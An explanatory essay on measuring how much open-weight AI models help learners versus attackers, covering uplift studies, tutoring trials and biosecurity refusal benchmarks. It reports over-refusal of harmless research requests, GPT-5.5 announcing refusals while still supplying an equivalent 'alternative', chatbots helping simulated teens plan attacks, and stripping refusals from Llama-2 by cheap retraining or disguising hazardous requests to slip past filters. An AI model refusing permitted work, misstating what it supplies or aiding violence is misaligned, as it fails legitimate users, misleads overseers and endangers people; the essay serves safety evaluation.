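# Dual-use knowledge in open AI models: help with learning, help with planning harm, and how the difference is measured

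## Open models, dual-use knowledge and uplift

Dual-use knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Biology and computer security contain a lot of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of it from the same papers, textbooks and forums that students and professionals read. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and change. Whether they should depends partly on how much such a model would help someone who wants to cause harm, which has proved hard to measure.

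Two people might ask a model why their cell culture keeps failing. One could be a student with a thesis to finish, and the other could want to grow cells as a step towards a weapon. If they describe the same symptoms, the right answer is the same for both. Nothing in the question distinguishes them, so a model that withheld the answer from the attacker would also withhold it from the student. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes the general point that the capability is "value neutral" and becomes risky through what somebody intends and does with it. Some requests do reveal their purpose, but a beginner's laboratory questions mostly don't.

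### Open and closed models

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software shows the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights whenever its predictions are wrong, until the predictions become good. The trained model is a very large file of these numbers. Whatever it has learned about viruses is spread through that file, so nobody can look up the relevant passage and delete it.

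The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in questions through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model (an open model, for short), anyone can download the weights, run them on their own or rented computers, and train them further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places these two approaches within a wider range of release options. For example, some companies let customers adapt a closed model through the company's service, and a few projects publish their training data and code along with the weights. Strictly, only these few projects come close to "open source", though people often use the phrase for any model they can download.

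For misuse, the most important step is making the weights downloadable. After that, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but other copies remain. The same freedom also makes open models valuable. Researchers can examine them, small organisations can adapt them to a neglected language or to medical note-taking, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

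Developers have four main places to put a safeguard against misuse. The weaknesses in the last column are ones that Bengio and colleagues report.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it does | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Removes hazardous material so that the model never learns it | Sorting errors in huge datasets; whether a text is harmful depends on context |
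| Refusal training | In the weights | Teaches the model to decline certain requests, while the knowledge stays | Attackers keep finding new ways round it |
| Safety classifier | Around the model, on the host's servers | Blocks flagged requests or answers | Needs extra computing power; some attacks get through |
| Account monitoring | In the host's records | Looks for signs of misuse so that the host can cut a user off | Some misuse is hard to detect; enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research |

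Anyone who downloads the model file gets the first two, but the other two remain on the developer's servers. Refusal training may also be lost, because the new owner can remove it with further training.

### Three questions about a model

Arguments about dangerous models often conflate three questions: whether the knowledge is in the model, whether the model will provide it, and whether the answer helps anyone succeed who would otherwise have failed.

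Different tests measure what a model knows, whether it answers harmful requests, and how much it helps people carry out a task. An examination can establish what the model knows. In one such test, which Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. To measure compliance, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how often it answers. To measure uplift, they give a task to participants with the model and to comparable participants without it, and see who gets further.

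A good score on whether a model has dual-use knowledge, whether it will share it, or whether its answers help the user is weak evidence about the other two. A model can have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or answer freely but be wrong. It can also give a correct answer that doesn't help, because the user had already found the information or because that step was never the obstacle. Willingness to answer matters a great deal for a closed model, where refusals and classifiers limit access to the knowledge. It matters much less for an open model, because a determined user can remove the refusals, so the argument has to rest on what the model knows and whether its answers help.

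The third question is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Suppose that 25 of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 30 of 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is then five percentage points, or a factor of 1.2. Without the internet-only group (the control group), the 30 successes would not show whether the model helped. Choosing the control group and the task is a matter of study design. What a given uplift means for a release is a question of marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines relative to existing risks and defences.

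Organisations do not all use "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it much as the institute did but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next. The word also suggests improvement, although a trial may find no effect or a negative one. A participant who trusts a model's confident but wrong answer can do worse than someone who used a search engine.

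### From intent to attack

Even a large uplift on one task is some way from an attack. In general terms, somebody must want to do harm (intent), find out what to do (knowledge), get hold of equipment and supplies (materials), be able to do the practical work (skill), and carry the plan through without anyone stopping them (execution). Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

P(attack) = P(intent) × P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(skill) × P(execution)

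where each term is the chance of getting through that stage, given success at the ones before it.

Because the chances at each stage multiply, the effect of help at any single stage is limited. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who intend harm can already find the knowledge they need. A model that supplied it to all of them would at most double the overall chance of harm, if it changed nothing else. But suppose also that only one in a hundred of those who get that far has the practical skill. A model that could teach the skill might then raise the chance a hundredfold. Much of the disagreement among experts is about which of these chances are small. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back. If they are right, a model that explains things well changes the overall chance rather little.

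The five stages are a simplification, and other analysts cut the chain differently. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses six quantities for one narrow scenario, a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work;
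- the share whom the authorities or other defences would still stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti puts the fourth of these at roughly three in ten million for biologists with a laboratory doctorate, and lower still for everyone else. These estimates are judgements based on case studies and expert opinion, with very wide margins, but they suggest that people like the second person in the cell-culture example are very rare. The possibility still worries people because, in the same model, an attack that succeeds in starting an epidemic could kill millions.

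Past attempts to cause harm have failed at different stages. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discusses Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about what the group was trying to produce. A decent explanation might have closed that gap in knowledge. In another of the cult's projects, the same scientist had the relevant written procedure but lacked the skill to make it work.

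The stages also affect one another, which the simple product does not account for. Sandbrink argues that more people may attempt a difficult project if a model makes it look achievable. Help with knowledge would then raise both the number who try and the share who succeed, but a study that assigns volunteers a task cannot measure the increase in attempts.

### The two studies of 2023

Much of the early argument about chatbots and biological weapons goes back to two small exercises. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran both, with Kevin Esvelt as senior author.

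The first, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), took place in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and several other chatbots, some of them open. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, explained in outline how laboratories produce such viruses, and suggested ways to get supplies and outside help. They gave most of this information without objection.

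Soice and colleagues concluded from this that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. An hour-long classroom exercise is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Nobody handled any equipment, so the exercise covered the knowledge stage and some of the planning around materials, but did not test skill. Soice and colleagues describe it as a qualitative exercise, without replicate prompts or detailed records, and say that the chatbots of the time could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the process. The students had also heard experts talk about biological risk beforehand, and they could use search engines on their own devices throughout. As Sandbrink pointed out, no group looked for the same information using the internet alone, so the exercise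 cannot show how much the chatbots contributed to what the students found.

The second study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), compared two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. One was the ordinary version, trained to refuse harmful requests, and the other had been retrained by outside developers to answer anything. The retraining cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million in rented computing for the original model. Seventeen participants, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, questioned both versions for one to three hours. They were asked to plan how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, chosen because present-day immunity makes it unlikely to spread again, and to make their pretended intentions obvious. This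 was meant to let a current model that refuses only blatant requests stand in for a future model that refuses every dangerous one.

The ordinary version refused nearly all the overtly malicious requests, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help. No participant assembled everything on the researchers' private checklist, although one came very close. Participants lost considerable time to invented citations and other false statements. When the researchers questioned the retrained model themselves, they were able to get every item that participants had missed. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its errors, which would be hard for a novice. The researchers had also trained this version on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

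Gopal and colleagues say that both versions had the same capabilities, so the comparison isolates willingness. It answers the second of the three questions but not the third. Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of theirs at SecureBio, saw the problem within days. In *Public Weights?*, Kaufman (2023) wrote that the paper did not settle between two messages: that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards, and that models without safeguards already help people towards a pandemic. Kaufman thought it had shown the first pretty well and wanted a follow-up on the second that included a group with no language model. *Propaganda or Science*, an online critique from the same year, was harsher. It reviewed the biological evidence in a policy paper that argued against powerful open models, and found that all of it, apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, came from one experiment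 without a control group.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and did not claim that the model supplied anything unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that people use language models all the time for things they could have looked up, because it is easier, and that a tutor that makes honest researchers more productive can presumably do the same for dishonest ones. This is a reasonable case for expecting some uplift, especially from better models, but it doesn't show how much. Kaufman guessed that a group without a language model would have done quite a bit worse. A prediction market put the chance of that at 17%.

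## What a model does for a student and for an attacker

A chatbot can help someone in at least five ways. It can find and combine scattered facts, explain them at the user's level, diagnose what went wrong, break a goal into ordered steps, and carry out some of the steps itself. Students and attackers can use all five, but each kind of help leaves different work for the user.

### Five kinds of help

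Suppose a student with no background in electronics wants to build a small weather station for a garden. The student first needs facts such as which sensors work with which circuit board and how other hobbyists' sensors survived a winter outdoors. These facts are scattered across manufacturers' data sheets and old forum threads, and a beginner may not know the words to search for. A model can put them together in one reply and save the student days of searching. It could save an attacker just as much time. Both still have to check that the facts are true and fit together, which is hard for a beginner.

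Unlike a data sheet, which is the same for every reader, a model can explain the material to a 14-year-old, answer follow-up questions and try a different analogy. What the student learns will also help with the next project. An explanation helps an attacker most when a misunderstanding would make the whole plan fail, as one may have done for Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist. But the user has to ask, and someone who is confidently wrong about a basic point has no reason to ask about it.

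Next, the finished station reads 45°C on a mild day. The sun may be shining on the sensor, a wire may be loose, or the program may contain a mistake. A model can rank these causes and suggest a test for each. This kind of help usually comes from a teacher or supervisor, and it is hard to look up because the answer depends on the case. Diagnosis may therefore be the most valuable of the five for a student working alone. It could be just as valuable to an attacker, who can't easily show failed work to an expert. But the user must still notice the fault, describe it accurately and carry out the test. Beginners often leave out the key detail because they don't know it is relevant.

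Besides supplying facts, a model can help by putting the steps in sequence. A novice who has all the facts can still waste weeks by, for example, sealing the sensor in its case before testing it indoors, or by not ordering first the parts that take longest to arrive. A student gets a workable plan but less practice at planning. An attacker gets the plan too, and may be encouraged to try. The user still has to supply the money, time and parts, and change the plan when something unexpected happens.

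Finally, the model can do some of the work. It can write the program that records the temperatures and, if it has access to a computer, install and test it. The student then has a working station but may have learned nothing about programming, which wouldn't matter to an attacker. The user still has to set the goal, give the model access, check the result and do anything physical, such as soldering. The model can do more of a task when more of it happens on a computer, so this kind of help matters more in cyber security than in biology.

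### Learning and assisted performance

Assisted performance is how well people do a task while they have the tool, and learning is what they can do afterwards without it. Schools care mostly about learning, so education trials usually end by testing students without the tool. An attacker may need only the result, and nobody can take away an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Misuse researchers normally measure uplift as a gain in assisted performance.

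*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a trial that measured both among nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with one of two AI tutors or with only their textbook and notes.

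Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 but differed in their prompts, the hidden instructions that accompany the student's messages. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The prompt for "GPT Tutor" contained the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the figures for the two tutors are differences from the textbook group.

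| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | +0.14 (48% better) | −0.05 (17% worse) |
| GPT Tutor | +0.36 (127% better) | no detectable difference |

GPT Base made students worse at mathematics, so it failed as a tool for schools. But it greatly improved their practice scores, which reflect what the tool adds while it is in use. The harm to learning is therefore no reassurance about misuse. However, the practice scores don't quite measure uplift in the usual sense, because the control group had textbooks but no internet.

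The trial also illustrates how much a novice's performance with a model's help depends on the model being right. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. It estimates that GPT Base raised practice scores by about 0.36 on problems the model always got right, but changed them by about −0.09 on problems where the model's reasoning was always wrong. On the latter, students did no better than with the textbook and perhaps slightly worse, so they apparently caught few of the mistakes. Current models are much more reliable at school mathematics, so the gain in practice would probably be larger today.

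Students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested the tutor in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023 (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). Each of the 194 students took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor, and half did them in the reverse order. The university's account of the preliminary analysis, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), gives average test scores of 4.4 after the tutor and 3.6 after the class. Students started from the same level, and their gains with the tutor were about double those from the class.

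The Harvard tutor used an OpenAI GPT model with instructions written by the course's teachers. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the tutor had the correct solutions in advance, revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try first. Staff supervised the sessions over Zoom. The experiment is good evidence that a model can teach introductory material, especially because the class it was compared with was already well taught. But students took the test at the end of each lesson, so it shows little about what they remembered later, and unsupervised students might not have worked as hard.

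How people use a tool may matter as much as its design. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. The results of the second cover 585 participants who solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After the researchers removed the assistant, the group that had been given it solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Within the assistant group, participants who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The few who had ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group. These differences don't establish that asking for answers lowered scores, because participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who used it differently probably differed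 in other ways too, even though they had done about equally well on a short pretest.

The same pattern appeared among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The group with AI was not significantly faster.

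The weakness at finding faults matters for misuse because an attacker who leaves the work to a model doesn't need to pass a quiz but does need to notice when something has gone wrong. Learning also matters more when the user has to work by hand, since a model can describe a movement without giving the user any practice at it. So assisted performance is the right thing to measure for an attacker, but over a long practical project it may depend partly on what the attacker has learned.

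### What the wider evidence on learning supports

The broadest summary of this research is Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), which Education Week covered in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). By the end of June 2026, the Stanford team had collected 1,686 papers, of which 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others did not try to establish cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since October 2025, for example, only 201 were randomised trials or similar comparisons.

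Walker and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand new material than when they use it to produce work, though neither reliably improves learning. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, immediately afterwards and a week later. In another, 85 Brazilian students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those without, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. The update's largest trial of a tutor for schoolchildren, with 6,997 American students aged roughly 11 to 14, found no overall improvement on a delayed test.

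One trial in the review is closer to a misuse study because its control group had a search engine. For 20 minutes, 91 German university students researched a scientific question using either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google, and then wrote recommendations. The chatbot users found the work easier, but their reasoning was worse. A model can therefore lower performance even while students still have the tool. ChatGPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of newer models.

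Walker and colleagues name mostly closed models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Most of the papers in the collection are preprints, and the results vary with the tool, the subject and the students. Summaries that report a large average benefit deserve particular caution. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes a review that found fatal flaws in recent favourable meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

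### Tutors that hold back the answer

These trials raise the possibility that one design could serve both education and safety. If a model made its users reason for themselves, students might learn more, and attackers who only wanted a result might find it slow and frustrating.

The benefit to students is less certain than it sounds. GPT Tutor avoided the harm caused by GPT Base, but its students did no better on the exam than those with a textbook. The Harvard tutor compared well with a class, but the trial didn't compare it with a tutor that gave full answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, using GPT-5 with 199 American college students. One group got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while the other got encouragement and hints first. The second group reported more mental effort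 and submitted more attempts, but the first group scored higher on the test afterwards.

Those extra attempts suggest that hints would slow an attacker down, but the Turkish trial suggests that the delay might be small. GPT Tutor held back answers, yet its students did far better in practice than those with GPT Base. Most of that advantage seems to come from the teachers' solutions in the prompt, because on problems that GPT-4 always got right, the two tutors raised practice scores by about the same amount. Students who got hints from a reliable model still reached the answer. This is only suggestive, because they were schoolchildren working on short problems and none of these trials asked anyone to defeat the tutor. Somebody planning an attack would have a stronger reason than a student to get around such guardrails, and Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish study, says in the March 2026 edition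 of Stanford's review that students "keep bypassing" them.

Making an open model hold back answers may be worth doing for the students' sake, but it adds little protection once the weights are public. The two Turkish tutors were the same model with different prompts, so none of the teaching design was in the weights. A school can set up an open model as a patient tutor and keep students to that version, but anyone who downloads the same weights can write a different prompt, or none, and ask for the answer. A developer could instead train the tutoring style into the weights, as Google did with LearnLM, a model it adapted for teaching. But if such a model were open, anyone who downloaded it could presumably train the style away, much as outside developers removed Llama 2's refusals.

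### Help that has little to do with learning

Courses teach much of the science that an attacker might need, but they mostly don't cover how to choose victims, avoid detection or obtain restricted materials. In the weather-station project, explaining why the sensor reads too high would help anyone with a sensor, while explaining how to hide the station in a neighbour's garden would teach the student nothing about weather.

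An explanation of how a virus enters a cell is useful for an exam or for vaccine research, and possibly for a weapon. Advice on which people would be easiest to hurt is useful mainly to someone who wants to hurt or protect them. Because there are far fewer innocent reasons to ask for that advice, the request is much stronger evidence of a plan to cause harm.

If a developer has to be strict somewhere, declining such requests for planning help also does less damage to teaching than declining questions about the science. A virology student needs to learn how viruses replicate, but can finish the degree without learning how to deceive a supplier. However, a careful attacker can ask the model only about the science and plan the rest alone, so a conversation with none of these features is weak evidence of good intentions.

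The wording of the request matters too. Many laboratories obtain restricted materials lawfully, and a new laboratory manager may need to know which licence to apply for. Asking how to get the materials without a licence, or how to hide their purpose from the seller, is a warning sign. So is asking how to reach and harm one of the groups most vulnerable to an epidemic, though asking which groups those are is an ordinary public health question.

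Even so, many people have good reasons to ask about all three. Security staff at a stadium need to know where a crowd is most exposed. Journalists investigate how smugglers evade export controls, and a supplier's safety staff study dishonest buyers' tricks so they can refuse their orders. Someone leaving a violent partner may need to avoid being found. Many of these people can use a general answer, or one about prevention, and don't need a plan against a particular target.

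Some legitimate users need specific details. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own computer systems, and a tester may have to get past a particular alarm on a particular network. The tester's request can look exactly like an intruder's, because the work is the same apart from the owner's permission. The contract granting that permission is outside the conversation, and an intruder can claim to have one.

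## Telling a learner's question from an attacker's

A company that hosts a chatbot can judge a risky question by its content and by what the company knows about the person asking. The content often doesn't show whether that person is a learner or an attacker, as in the cell-culture example. Judging the person is no easier, because most users are strangers to the company and can falsely claim to be virologists. Researchers have studied judgements of content much more closely than judgements of the person, mainly in biology.

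### Judging by content

The most detailed attempt in biology to tell a learner's question from an attacker's is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three sets according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Questions | What they ask about | Who should get an answer |
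|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics that could contribute to mass harm | Nobody, except vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with real uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The text of a question isn't always enough to decide whether a model should answer it. A model should answer the 149 questions in the dual-use set for a virologist whose institution oversees the work, but not for an anonymous user who types the same words.

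Since a public chatbot has no information about which users are verified researchers, Marshall and colleagues combined the catastrophe and dual-use sets into 398 questions that a model should refuse. They asked each of 52 models every question ten times. A reply counted as a refusal unless it contained the specific thing requested, so an answer with warnings still counted as an answer.

The strictest model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the 398 questions, and the least strict refused 5.6%. The strictest open model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%, and anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

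Over-refusal, declining a legitimate and harmless request, was much less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, answered the fewest, at 76.3%. Most of the questions it wrongly refused asked for basic or well-known information on risky subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such mistakes to poor judgement about questions close to the dangerous area, and suggests that defining the boundary better would reduce them. That seems right for the harmless questions, but it would not help with the 149 dual-use questions, where the right response depends on who is asking.

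A model can become stricter without refusing many more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 398 questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless questions moved by no more than about two percentage points. None of its refusals in May came from a filter around the model, but nearly all of them did in July, so Google had probably added or extended a safety classifier. Over the same period, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A refusal score therefore describes a service on a particular date, and it can change without any announcement.

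The benchmark also revealed a danger that many developers seem to have overlooked when building their safeguards. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. That theme made up 42% to 45% of the questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that the language model Beam refused 62.9% of the catastrophe questions and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Beam was slightly more likely to answer the catastrophe questions, which are not meant to be answered for anyone, than the dual-use ones, which are meant to be answered for verified researchers.

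All of these tests measure compliance. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful, and they describe the scores as an upper limit on access to information rather than a measure of uplift. They also asked each question on its own, without follow-ups or any attempt to get around a refusal.

### Why a refusal rate misleads

A model can refuse a lot of questions without refusing the right ones. Youden's J, a standard statistic for tests that sort cases into two groups, measures the difference:

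J = share of dangerous questions refused − share of harmless questions refused

A perfect safeguard scores 1. A model that refuses every question or none scores 0, because it does not separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. A negative score means the model refuses the harmless ones more often.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, calculated J for 19 models. They wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group share a task and differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the dual-use version. If a model refuses one version and answers another, the target is the likely reason.

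Individual models refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of all requests. The table shows six of the 19 models. J compares the harmless and dual-use columns.

| Model | All requests refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
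| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, so its J is close to zero. On refusal rate alone, it would look like the safest of the 19 models. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the two groups apart but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. The overall refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 75.0% in version 4.5 to 90.9% in version 4.7. Version 4.5 already refused every dual-use request, so almost all of the increase came from harmless requests.

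Kimi K2.6, an open model, refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous questions in BioTIER. The two benchmarks use different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers also often reach open models through hosting companies, which may add their own filters.

J also has a weakness, because it depends on someone's decision about which questions are dangerous. The dual-use requests in RefusalBench could have a legitimate purpose. For instance, a protein that binds to a toxin could become part of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused those 96% of the time. When these are used as the dangerous group, its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Its low score in the table may simply reflect a policy of helping researchers who work on dangerous subjects, and whether that is a fault is a matter of judgement.

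Sometimes a model should refuse nothing, even when the material is dangerous. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 94 sequences (57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless ones), which gives a J of 0.20. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89 (71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless ones), which gives 0.53. The task was to catch toxins, and a model can't do that if it refuses to examine them. Opus 4.8 therefore did worse where it mattered most, despite its better J, because it examined fewer of the toxin stand-ins.

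Measured rates of over-refusal differ greatly between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions in BioTIER but refused 57.9% of the harmless requests in RefusalBench. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, while RefusalBench asks for detailed design work. Someone revising for an exam will therefore probably meet few refusals from most models, while a doctoral student designing proteins may meet many, depending on the model.

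### Hidden purposes and partial refusals

People can hide a harmful aim in innocent-looking questions. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well safeguards handle this. They gave 61 routine tasks adapted from published research to AI agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using files and software. They also gave the agents 46 invented tasks that resembled ordinary research but concealed a hazard, which the agents could find only by analysing the attached data.

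Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, giving it a J below zero. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model started work. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

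Wintermute and colleagues think that the filters were reacting to surface wording. Their routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen", and their hazardous tasks avoided the obvious ones. A filter that relied on vocabulary was bound to do badly on these tasks, so the rates show that a filter can do worse than chance when someone chooses the words carefully, but not how often filters go wrong in everyday use. When asked to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused about 15% to 20% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% before. But the filters blocked so many runs that this estimate rests on a small sample.

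Models sometimes refuse a harmful request even when it is disguised. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task deliberately worded to hide its harmful purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it on every attempt.

Even a correct refusal may not withhold much. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, so any refusals came from the models themselves. Three specialists talked with them for about 22 hours. The models tended to discuss risky subjects in general terms but withhold the details that someone would need to act. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much they help novices, though an experienced person could still benefit from high-level direction.

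That line could keep students from getting practical help with a failing experiment, but it didn't seem to in this case. The later of the two versions refused no questions in SecureBio's tests of troubleshooting in virology and molecular biology. Those tests leave out overtly hazardous material, so the model seems to have reacted to practical detail only when it came with a visible danger.

GPT-5.5 sometimes gave useful content even when it refused. On one task in a protein-design test, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks because it went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. Weidener and colleagues found a milder version of this in nine of 18 leading models, which refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave hedged, partial help with at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave such help with 64.3% of the requests.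 Counting only refusals and answers misses this behaviour. Nobody has yet graded those partial answers for whether they would help anyone.

In one of SecureBio's conversations, GPT-5.5 offered to help "if your goal is legitimate" and then continued as though the user had said it was. Even if the user had said so, it could have been a lie. To judge this more reliably, the service would need information about the user beyond the user's own claims.

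### Judging by the person

Sometimes users reveal their intentions without being asked. In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, tested how chatbots respond when this happens. Their testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes how they gradually moved the conversation from grievance and distress towards planning an attack. They asked about targets and weapons only after signalling violent intent. The test covered 720 responses from 10 chatbots in 18 scenarios, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*.

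Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots tested gave usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped.

Many such questions are unremarkable on their own. New pupils want a map of the school, and voters look up the address of a party's office. The earlier messages made these questions alarming, so a filter that checks each message separately could not have detected the danger. Those messages gave the chatbots information about the person that is usually missing, but most of the chatbots used it poorly.

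This was a compliance test with no control group, so it can't show uplift. It also included no innocent users, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools would have scored perfectly. Without a rate of wrongful refusals, nobody can calculate J. OpenAI and Google objected that they had introduced newer models since the test. That is a good reason not to treat the percentages as current, but it isn't evidence that the newer models do better.

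A company can also look at an account over weeks or months and step in when it sees signs of danger, but it has to decide how. OpenAI faced this decision before a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI's abuse-detection work identified an account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral and only banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself.

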